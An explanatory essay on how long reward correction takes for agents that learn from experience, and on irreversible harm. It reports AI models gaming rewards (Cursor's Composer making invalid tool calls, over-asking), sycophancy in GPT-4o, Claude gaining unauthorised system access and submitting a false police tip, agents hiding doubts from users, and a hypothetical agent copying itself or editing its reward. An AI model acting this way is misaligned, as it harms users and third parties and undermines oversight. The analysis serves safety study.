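# Irreversible harm and the delay in correcting the rewards of AI agents that learn from experience

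## The proposal to correct rewards after complaints

Reward correction means changing an AI agent's goal after people see what the agent does and object. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, David Silver and Richard Sutton count it among the safety benefits of agents that learn mainly from the real consequences of their own actions. They argue that if such an agent starts with a badly chosen goal, people will show concern and the goal can often change in response. The obvious weakness is that some damage is complete, or can no longer be stopped, before anyone complains. How much that matters depends on how long a correction takes and what the agent can do in the meantime.

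Sutton, a Turing Award winner, co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that the proposal builds on. Silver, once Sutton's student, worked at Google DeepMind on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaStar. Both have since founded companies to build agents of this kind. Silver's London startup, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning, as Jeremy Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026). Sutton left the research firm Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026).

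### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An *agent*, a program that can act and observe the results, takes an *action* that changes its surroundings. It then receives a new observation and a *reward*, a single number produced by a rule the designers choose. For a chess program, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely and actions that led to low reward less likely.

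What the agent maximises is a running total of rewards, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If rewards arrive daily, a reward one year away counts for about 2.6 percent as much as an immediate one when γ is 0.99, and about 69 percent as much when γ is 0.999. An agent that pursues goals over months or years needs a γ very close to 1.

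Learning would be impractical if an agent had to wait a year to find out whether a plan was good, so most agents also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the future reward that a situation or plan will bring. A chess program's value function gives a high number to a strong position long before the game ends. Many agents also have a *world model*, which predicts what their actions will lead to. Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant that could recommend a local gym or a health podcast. The world model would predict how the user's heart rate and sleep might change after each recommendation, and what the user might say next, and the agent would use these predictions to choose between them. The agent updates the model as it sees how its predictions turn out.

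An agent receives a reward after something has happened. When it plans ahead, it generally picks its plans using its value function, which estimates what is worth doing, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). So a new reward rule does not change the agent's habits until those estimates change too.

### Experiential agents and grounded rewards

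Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of human text and then from human ratings. A rater decides whether an answer is good, or which of two answers is better. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, because the rater decides before the answer has had any consequences. An expert who rates a piece of health advice, for example, never learns what happened to the person who followed it. They also think that prejudgement limits what an agent can achieve, because if a strategy is better than the rater realises, the rater marks it down and the agent drops it.

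An *experiential agent* keeps learning while people use it. Silver and Sutton imagine its experience as one long stream of actions and observations that may run for years, whereas a chatbot mostly has short, separate conversations. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton objects that a language model's weights (the internal numbers that store what it has learned) never change while it is talking to people. In his design for a successor, which he presented as *The Oak Architecture*, every component learns continually.

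The chapter uses three examples throughout. A health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices tracks sleep, activity and diet for many months and adjusts its advice. A language tutor follows a student's progress in Spanish over months or years. A science agent works towards a goal such as reducing carbon dioxide by analysing observations, running simulations and suggesting experiments or interventions in the real world. Silver and Sutton note that in all three cases a single step may bring no benefit, or even do some harm, in the short run and still contribute to long-term success. This is a large part of such agents' appeal, but it also makes complaints harder to interpret, because a user who is unhappy in the third week may be seeing a bad plan or the unpleasant early part of a good one.

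Silver and Sutton want rewards to be based on measurements instead of prejudgements. A *grounded reward* is a number computed from events in the world. The health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, the tutor's could be exam results, and the science agent's could be measured carbon dioxide levels. They list dozens of other candidates, including profit, sales, error rates, energy consumption and "likes". People can also supply grounded rewards if they report a consequence. Someone who has eaten a cake and says it was tasty gives the agent a grounded signal, while an expert who approves of the recipe after reading it does not.

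### The two-level scheme

Silver and Sutton accept that pursuing a single measured signal does not seem to suit a general assistant that users can steer towards whatever they want. They propose making the reward adjustable. They present this as a sketch of one approach that may work, and add that others may be possible.

In the sketch, a neural network computes the reward. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user, such as the user's stated goal, and with the environment, such as readings from a fitness tracker, and outputs a single number. Because the user's goal is part of the input, the same network can select heart rate for one request and exam marks for another. The agent then uses the number as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. The user can also report how satisfied they are, and the system uses that feedback to fine-tune how the network selects and combines the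 measurements.

Silver and Sutton describe this in words, as a "bi-level optimisation process". In the usual notation for nested problems of this sort, with φ standing for the adjustable settings of the reward network, it comes to:

- lower level: find the behaviour π(φ) that earns the most total reward under the network with settings φ;
- upper level: find the settings φ for which people give the best feedback on π(φ).

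The proposal is attractive because a little human feedback at the upper level can direct a lot of unsupervised learning at the lower level. But since the feedback is sparse, the agent takes most of its actions between pieces of feedback, while pursuing a reward that nobody has yet objected to.

Silver and Sutton give the goal "improve my fitness" as an example and suggest a reward that depends on heart rate, sleep and steps. To illustrate one pass with made-up numbers, suppose the network's first rule adds daily steps, in thousands, to hours of sleep and subtracts 0.1 for every heartbeat per minute above 60 at rest. The agent's world model predicts that two gym visits a week would give 7,000 steps, 7.5 hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 66, for a reward of 7 + 7.5 − 0.6 = 13.9. It predicts that a long run every day would give 14,000 steps, 7 hours of sleep and a resting heart rate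 of 62, for a reward of 14 + 7 − 0.2 = 20.8, so the agent recommends the runs.

Six weeks later, the user has knee pain of 4 out of 10 and reports being unhappy. The system cuts the weight on steps to a fifth of its previous value and subtracts 3 points for each point of pain. The gym plan now scores 1.4 + 7.5 − 0.6 = 8.3, and the daily runs score 2.8 + 7 − 0.2 − 12 = −2.4, so the agent switches to the gym. The scheme has worked as intended after one complaint, but the correction only changes the next plan. Rest will probably heal a tendon inflamed by six weeks of running, but if the running has worn away cartilage, the user will still have a bad knee, however well the new reward guides later plans.

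Silver and Sutton do not specify how often users would give feedback, how the system would turn "unhappy" into new weights, or whether the agent would stop acting while the change takes effect. Byrnes guesses that the scheme is a small learning system inside the reward function, which is trained by something like a "good" button and a "bad" button and sets the weights on perhaps a hundred real-world measurements. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton instead describe human feedback as the agent's one overall objective and the reward built from measurements as a tool for reaching it. The two descriptions may not be equivalent, because an agent whose overall objective is good feedback has a reason to influence that feedback, whether honestly or dishonestly. It would not have that reason if the feedback only adjusted its reward from outside.

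### What Silver and Sutton claim for correction

Silver and Sutton's central claim is that "misaligned reward functions can often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". A misaligned reward function favours something people do not want. They also argue that an agent that learns from experience could recognise that it is causing concern, dissatisfaction or distress and change what it does. A fixed system could not do this, or adjust to a pandemic or broken hardware. Silver and Sutton count the ability to adapt as a separate safety benefit.

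They illustrate the correction of rewards with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment they cite from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine tries to make as many paperclips as possible, and does so so effectively that it uses up everything else. They write that if the reward were adjustable, signs of human concern could lead to the goal being changed before paperclip production consumes all of the Earth's resources. This standard of success is rather generous, because a correction made after the machine had consumed a tenth of those resources would meet it.

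The proposal compares an agent's rewards to the goals that people set for each other. People revise such goals when they see someone gaming the system, neglecting long-term well-being or causing unwanted effects. The comparison is fair, but it also shows that changing a goal may not undo the harm it has already caused. If a company pays its staff per policy sold and discovers that they have been selling useless policies to pensioners, it can change the bonus scheme within the month, but the pensioners will still have the policies.

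Silver put the idea more strongly in April 2025 on Google DeepMind's podcast. He said an agent asked to improve someone's health might begin with resting heart rate, then add anxiety to the measures in its reward after the user said that anxiety mattered too. The host, the mathematician Hannah Fry, described a system rewarded only for a low resting heart rate and pointed out that a heart rate of zero would score very well. Silver replied that the system could draw on human feedback, such as a user saying they were starting to feel uncomfortable. He applied the same reasoning to the paperclip example, saying that a system with human well-being as its overall goal, able to understand signals of distress and happiness, would change course "the moment" it started to make too many paperclips and upset people.

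That is a bigger claim than the one in the chapter, where correction is incremental and happens over time. On the podcast there is hardly any delay. Fry's example shows why the delay matters. A heart rate that drifted down over some weeks would probably leave the user dizzy and tired, and the user could say so while there was still time, but a drug that stopped the heart in a minute would kill the user before they could give feedback. Silver did say that he did not claim to have the answers, that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research, and that "we're not there yet".

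Silver and Sutton claim only that correction "often" works, and they say that, as with human goal-setting, there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. They also accept that experiential learning will increase certain safety risks. They write that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to step in, and so require a high bar of trust and responsibility. Agents that move away from human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. Both problems weaken a correction scheme that relies on people noticing trouble, because people have fewer chances to look and understand less of what they see.

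Silver and Sutton also mention a safeguard that nobody has to design. Progress that depends on physical experience can go no faster than the experiments, which they suggest may slow the pace at which AI improves itself. A new drug, for example, needs real-world trials even if an AI designed it. Slow experiments may well have this effect, but they also delay the discovery of harm. If a drug's benefit takes three years to show, its harm may take as long. An agent that acts through software, by moving money or changing records, is not slowed by physical experiments.

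### The objection

A correction can prevent or limit harm only if somebody can see the harm, somebody reports it in a form that reaches the reward, and there is still something left to save or repair. Any of these conditions can fail even when the scheme is running as designed. A user whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel fine and report high satisfaction. Someone who is harmed without being a user, such as a person living downstream of a factory, has no way to rate the agent that runs it. Even a prompt and accurate complaint is useless if it is about a death or an emptied account. Byrnes adds that an update after the fact comes too late if the agent's plan is to copy itself out of its developers' reach or edit its own reward. These cases are consistent with the word "often". Many bad rewards do slow, visible damage that people can repair, and Silver and Sutton's proposal is sensible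 for those. The dispute is over the remaining cases, where the outcome depends on how long it takes to stop the agent from repeating a harmful action.

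## The steps of a correction and their delays

The *correction lag* is the time from a harmful action to the moment the agent's behaviour has changed. Retraining is the part that developers can most easily measure and speed up, but in Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme it comes late in the sequence. A full correction has roughly seven steps:

1. The effect appears. A transfer to the wrong bank account shows at once, while a poor diet may take months to show in a blood test.
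2. Somebody notices it, which may never happen if the harm is too rare for any one user to see a pattern.
3. Somebody connects it with the agent. A user who sleeps badly may blame a new mattress before blaming the health assistant.
4. Somebody reports it in a form that reaches the reward.
5. The developer, or an automatic process, changes the reward.
6. The developer retrains the model under the new reward and tests it.
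7. The developer deploys the new version.

The lag is the sum of these delays, and if one of the steps never happens, the lag never ends. A developer can stop the harm before the reward is corrected by switching the agent off, giving it a new instruction or restoring an older version. None of these changes the reward, so the same behaviour may come back the next time someone trains a model on that reward.

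Write L for the lag in days, and h(t) for the harm that arrives per day, t days after the first harmful action. The total harm is then

H = ∫₀ᴸ h(t) dt + C

The integral adds up the harm over the whole lag. C is the *committed harm*, which results from the agent's actions but occurs after it stops. If the daily harm is constant, the formula becomes H = hL + C.

### Why faster retraining can save so little

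Suppose a chain of gyms uses an agent to manage memberships and rewards it for monthly revenue. The agent learns that revenue is higher when it leaves cancellation requests unanswered, and people who have left go on paying a total of $1,000 a day. The charges show up on monthly card statements, which many people don't read, and those who do read them blame the gym's staff at first. It takes 60 days for the complaints to reach the developer as a fault in the agent. Changing the reward, retraining, testing and deployment take another five hours. Payments already in the banking system cost former members a further $2,000 after the agent has stopped. The total is

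$1,000 × 60 + $1,000 × 5/24 + $2,000 = $60,000 + $208 + $2,000 = $62,208.

If the developer could do the last three steps instantly, former members would save $208, or about a third of one percent. Halving the time to detection would save them $30,000, but neither change would reduce the committed $2,000.

Harm doesn't always occur at a steady rate. If the chain gives the agent more and more branches and the overcharging doubles every 20 days, former members lose about $202,000 in 60 days but only about $53,000 in the first 30. Finding the fault in 30 days instead of 60 would prevent nearly three-quarters of the loss. But an agent that deletes a customer's only copy of a database does all its harm to that customer in the first minute, so a faster correction can protect only other customers.

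### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please, and OpenAI found and stopped the fault within a week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours.

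The first remedy therefore came about three days after the new model first reached users, and the full one after about five. OpenAI didn't have to retrain a model, because the old version was still available. But neither remedy corrected the reward, and on 2 May OpenAI was still working to understand the failure and make longer-term improvements.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, the company judged that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the button data had probably increased the sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The update was partly meant to make better use of user feedback, so an attempt to improve the reward seems to have helped cause the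 harm.

User feedback had also failed to reveal the problem before the launch. OpenAI had run A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The automated test results were generally good too, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

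Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that a thumbs-up is not the kind of feedback they want. A user usually presses the button before acting on the advice, so by Silver and Sutton's definition the rating is closer to a prejudgement than to a grounded reward. Someone who left a job on ChatGPT's encouragement might rate the advice very differently three months later. That rating would be better evidence, but waiting for it would delay the correction by three months. OpenAI was able to act within days because it noticed the flattery and did not wait to see what people did because of it.

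### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has come closer to continual learning from users. It first tried the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

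0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to make the suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

The first four steps of a correction take almost no time here. The programmer sees a bad suggestion immediately, knows where it came from and reports it by declining it. But the reward measures only whether the programmer accepts the code, so an accepted suggestion still receives a reward of 0.75 even if it has a security hole that nobody spots for a year.

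In March 2026 Cursor described similar training for Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which the company collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from real use, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. The company then tests the new version for unexpected regressions and deploys it if none are serious. The cycle takes about five hours. Users give feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. In A/B testing, a measure of how often Composer's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delay fell by 10.3 percent.

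Cursor also found Composer gaming its reward in two ways. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally threw away training examples in which the call was invalid. A failed task earned a negative reward but an invalid call earned nothing, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

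The other case was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Asking is often appropriate, but the reward did not penalise asking too much. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. The engineers caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

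These cases show that the five-hour figure covers only part of a reward correction. Composer's weights can change every five hours while its reward stays the same. When the reward was wrong, a person had to discover the problem, work out its cause and write a new rule. Jackson and colleagues do not say how long that took. Until the reward is corrected, fast training makes matters worse because each cycle strengthens the behaviour that the faulty reward favours. At one version every five hours, a fault that goes unnoticed for a week affects more than 30 rounds of training.

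Cursor's conditions are also unusually good for quick correction. Programmers read much of what Composer produces, and bad code often fails soon after someone runs it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer background tasks, but also clearer, since the user will be judging a finished result.

### Anthropic's detection delays

Three disclosures by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, give dates for the early steps. They cover Claude's actions during testing and internal use, including several cases in which it gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

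| Action | When it happened | When Anthropic discovered it | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of three cases of unauthorised access | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 85 to 114 |
| Fourth case of unauthorised access | January 2026 | August 2026 | 182 to 242 |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident involving its own models. The review covered 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic had found all three cases by 24 July. For the April incidents, nearly all of the delay therefore came before anyone looked. Anthropic informed the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected anything, so a correction scheme that depended on their complaints would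 not have started by then.

That first search missed the January case. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

The false police tip is a clearer example of harm that the people affected could not report. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming that it might have information on a case. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that the tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after it arrived, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's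 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was still modifying its training in October to make further misbehaviour less likely.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip, describes the real-world impact of the cases it covers as minimal. Detection was also harder than it would be with an ordinary product, because no customer was waiting to see the result. Users of a health assistant or a shopping agent can object, at least if they find out what it did.

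### Whether agents tell users what they did

Often only the agent can warn the user of a possible mistake. In October 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents built on large language models do so (*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, 2026). In a typical task, the user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The search tool shows one reservation but reports that two match, so the one shown may belong to a different Sophia Silva. A careful agent would open the second reservation or ask the user which one to cancel. The researchers also accept the agent going ahead if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

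They tested that third course on 13 agents, using 16 tasks and about 80 runs for each agent. The tool's description said that the action could be undone at any time, and the agent had another tool for undoing it. Twelve agents acted on the visible record in at least some runs, and 11 of them told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs. The test was lenient, since a final message passed if it contained a word such as "both" or "another" that hinted at a second record. Making the action reversible also led some agents that had held back when it was permanent to act more often, and users often weren't told that they might need to undo the result.

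The agent also has to tell the user in time. When the action was permanent, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, mentioned the other match in 63 percent of the runs in which it acted, but only after the action had gone through. In the flight example, the user could complain only after the reservation was gone.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, the newest models Zhao and colleagues studied, were not tested with reversible actions, so the poor disclosure rate describes somewhat older agents. The newest models did better in the test with permanent actions. When the search reported a second match, they opened the other record every time and never acted without asking. They may therefore be less likely to end up with something to disclose.

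This caution disappeared when the search gave no sign of a second record. The researchers took tau-bench, a standard simulation of customer service for an online shop, and added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the one making the request. The shop's lookup tool returned the wrong customer first and did not mention the other. Thirteen earlier agents changed the wrong customer's account, or used that customer's payment method, in 23 percent of 1,131 conversations. In 19 percent they did so without first questioning whether they had the right account. Two of the newest models made the same mistake in about one conversation in five. The researchers created the clash of names on purpose, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in real shops. The harmed customer would have to report the mistake, but takes no part in the conversation and may find out only when a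 parcel fails to arrive. Even then, the customer would have no reason to suspect an AI agent that was serving somebody else.

No change to the agent's reward can completely solve this problem, as a short proof by Zhao and colleagues implies. Let α₁(π) be the probability that an agent with behaviour π acts before asking a question when one record matches, and α₂(π) the same probability when two match. If everything the agent can look up is statistically the same in both situations, then

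α₁(π) = α₂(π) for every π.

Retraining can make the agent ask more often, but it will ask just as often when there is only one customer and the question is pointless. The fix that worked was to make the lookup tool require a street address and return an account only if the address matched. When the simulated user knew the address and gave it truthfully, agents never changed the wrong account, and they completed 66.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 66.0 percent when there was only one customer. So even a good complaint may need to go to whoever maintains a database, and a system that turns all complaints into new reward weights would misdirect it.

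### What a late correction still achieves

A slow correction can still be valuable because it protects every later user. In the gym example, the fault costs former members about $62,000 before it ends. Another year at the same rate would have cost them $365,000 more. A company that finds its staff mistreating customers may have to retrain them office by office, whereas OpenAI replaced a faulty model across ChatGPT in about a day. But a bad update reaches everyone just as fast, which makes a delay in correcting it more dangerous.

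Cursor adds an argument for learning from real users. Jackson and colleagues point out that in a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts that score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a kind of bug report. A developer who avoided live learning might not discover some of these faults until after releasing a finished model, and would then have a slower way to fix them.

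This is a good argument for software, where the person who asked for the work usually finds out if it fails. It is weaker when users like the fault. Jackson and colleagues make their claim only for cases where the reward truly captures what users want, and users' ratings probably helped push OpenAI's model towards flattery. When Cursor's model asked too many questions, the engineers caught the problem by monitoring the overall rate of editing, whereas a single user would have seen only a reasonable question.

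Some of the delay is also worth keeping. Cursor tests each new version before release because a correction can introduce new faults, and OpenAI spread its rollback over a day to avoid causing new problems. Cutting these steps would save hours at most and could introduce a fault that also takes time to correct. Faster detection doesn't have this drawback, but its value depends on how much harm is still to come. It helps most with a fault that would recur in millions of conversations, and hardly at all with an action that happens once and cannot be undone.

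## What makes a harm irreversible

An action is irreversible in the plainest sense if no later actions can return the world to its state before it. Under a second definition, based on value, an action is irreversible if it permanently lowers the value of the best outcome still attainable. The two definitions usually agree. Where they differ, the second is generally closer to what people mean by irreversible harm, though much depends on who the outcome is best for.

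### Getting back to a state, or to its value

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turn the first definition into a formula. The *reachability* of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ],

where π is a course of action, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, E stands for the average over chance events, and γ discounts slow routes. If γ is 1, R is simply the highest possible chance of ever getting there. When x is the state after an action and y is the state before it, R = 0 means that there is no way back.

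This test gives the same score, 0, to breaking one vase and breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also measure how many other states an action makes unreachable. A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has eight possible states. While all three vases are intact, the agent can reach all eight states. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, a loss of 4/8 or 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one, a loss of 7/8 or 0.875. This measure depends on the size of the damage, but it still treats every state as equally worth keeping. Some tasks also require irreversible changes, so an agent that refused them all could not, for example, crack eggs to make an omelette.

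The second definition avoids this problem. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls an environment recoverable if

max g*(s) − min g*(s) = 0,

where g*(s) is the best average reward an agent can earn in the long run when it starts from state s, and the maximum and minimum run over all states. Stirring cream into coffee is harmless by this test, although nobody can get the cream out again. Dropping a glass is not, if the agent needs the glass and has only some glue.

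This version has two weaknesses as a measure of harm. A long-run average ignores anything temporary, so two years of pain followed by full recovery would count as no loss. The result also depends on whose reward goes into the formula. Suppose an online photo service rewards its agent for revenue, and the agent deletes a customer's only wedding pictures. The company can still earn as much as before, so measured by the agent's reward, nothing irreversible has happened. A reward that needs correcting is therefore a poor measure of the harm it causes. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a measure called attainable utility, which averages the change in the best attainable value over many different rewards. It would help here only if one of those rewards reflected the customer's interest in the pictures.

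Reversibility also depends on the surroundings and on who is trying to undo the action. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) simulated a robot arm that learns to push objects around a table. At the hardest setting, 95 percent of test runs ended with the object on the floor and out of the arm's reach. When the researchers added a soft shelf just below the table's edge, the object left the table just as often, but the arm could always get it back. Even without the shelf, a person could have picked the object up from the floor.

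### Degrees of repair

Most harms fall somewhere between a perfect undo and a total loss.

| Degree | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly undone | An agent creates an unwanted file, then deletes it | Nothing |
| Undone at a cost | An agent books the wrong ticket and cancels it for a fee | The fee |
| Compensated but not undone | An agent emails the wrong prices to customers and sends a correction with a discount | Customers have read the first email |
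| Stopped but not repaired | A firm withdraws an AI tool after its staff have lost the skill to work without it | The lost skill |
| Permanent | An agent deletes the only copy of a set of research data | The whole loss |

Several of these examples come from *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), which sorts agents' actions into four classes. It puts the cancelled ticket and the corrected email in the same class, "compensable". For harm it seems better to separate them, because the traveller loses only a fee, while the email's readers may already have acted on the wrong prices. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation once the agent has acted, or fully meet a request that conflicts with an irreversible act. This isn't a deep result, since it follows directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice because even a more capable model cannot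 unsend an email, while whoever runs the email system can add a delay before sending.

The fourth row is easy to overlook because the agent has stopped and the problem looks solved. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who do a task either with their own skill or with AI, and who tend to copy their more successful peers. Their skill grows with practice and fades when they rely on AI. In the model, a temporary benefit such as a period of low prices can leave a population dependent on AI even after the benefit returns to its original level, because people have lost the skills they would need to go back. This result comes from mathematics and simulation, not from observing real workers, but it shows how an effect can persist after its cause is removed.

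The law sometimes decides by category whether a harm is reversible. Under Article 7(2)(i) of the EU's AI Act, which concerns how easily people can correct or reverse an AI system's results, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights cannot count as easily reversible. This default is cautious but crude because it covers a day's headache as well as kidney failure.

### How reversibility expires

An action that somebody could undo today may be permanent next month. Suppose a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, and an agent wrongly deletes one file a day. An owner who notices after 30 days can restore every file, but one who notices after 60 days can restore only the last 30. Every deletion was reversible when the agent made it, and which ones became permanent depended on the correction lag. *POLAR* (2026), a system by Kang, Cho and colleagues that checks agents' actions in advance,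 has a separate category for such actions, which it counts as reversible only while a stated condition, such as a deadline, still holds.

An action can also stop being reversible when other people build on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with four versions of a text file. An agent edited the file, a colleague changed a different paragraph, and they then restored a copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four cases, this brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work. A more careful method, which compared the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. But when the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, that method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a similar database test, an agent created a table and somebody added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly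 to its earlier state, which is a perfect reversal by the first definition even though the added row was lost.

Sharing information is especially hard to reverse, because deleting a message from the server does not erase it from the memory of someone who has read it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a local file does not retract a software release, and that cancelling an agent's action does not remove data it has already copied. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, therefore has a class called "agent-reversible" for actions where the system can restore the agent's own state, although the effect may already have been seen outside the system.

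### The value of waiting to find out

Economists showed in the 1970s why irreversible choices call for extra caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land. An owner who builds now loses the wilderness for good, but one who waits may learn how valuable it is and can still build later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they care only about the average result and not about risk.

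The reason is that someone who waits can choose after learning the facts. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets this out for two periods. Write P for the future benefit of preserving the land and D for the future benefit of developing it. Then

E[max(P, D)] ≥ max(E[P], E[D]).

On the left, the owner learns the values of P and D and then takes the larger. On the right, the owner takes whichever is larger on average and cannot switch later. The difference between the two sides is the *quasi-option value*, the value of the chance to learn for someone who has kept the choice open.

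To put numbers on it, suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses L with probability 0.1. Waiting one period reveals which case holds and keeps 95 percent of the gain. The expected values are

- act now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × L = 9 − 0.1L;
- wait: 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55, because in the bad case the decision-maker does nothing.

Acting first is better only if 9 − 0.1L is more than 8.55, so L must be below 4.5. Someone who overlooked the option of waiting would act whenever the average result was positive, which is the case for any L below 90. If L is 50, they would act and gain 4 on average, although waiting would gain 8.55 on average.

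*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states the same rule in words, that an investor should invest only when the cost of deferring is greater than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Here deferring loses 0.45 (9 minus 8.55) and the information is worth 0.1L, so the two are equal when L is 4.5.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later made this approach standard for business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a call option on a share, which is the right, but not the duty, to buy it at a set price. Building uses up the option, so the factory must also earn enough to cover the option's value. Fisher argued that this option value and the earlier one are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*,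 separates them more precisely. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of waiting. With L at 50, the first is 5, the expected loss that learning avoids. The second is 8.55 − 4 = 4.55, which is lower by the 0.45 lost through delay.

But waiting is not always right. If waiting kept only half of the gain, acting now would be better for any L below 45. A patient with a fast-growing tumour may be in that position. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that the costs of a protective policy can be irreversible too, as when a business buys equipment that has only one use. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for extra caution can also fail if people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

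### When waiting teaches nothing

The example assumes that the facts come out whether or not anyone acts. If they come out only when someone acts, acting later is worth 8.55 − 0.1L, which is worse than acting now for every value of L, so the choice is between acting now and never acting. Experiential agents will often be in this position, since Silver and Sutton want them to learn from the consequences of their own actions. For example, an agent can't find out how a user responds to a new training plan until the user tries it.

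Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to proposals for delaying AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed that society learns about the risks as time passes and concluded that adoption should be gradual. Gans calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which harm shows up only through use. Gans finds that if society can later abandon the technology, it should either adopt it fully, and so discover any harm quickly, or not adopt it at all. If adoption is irreversible, partial adoption is best when the probability of harm is neither very low nor very high. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans therefore recommends more small experiments while society can still limit the damage.
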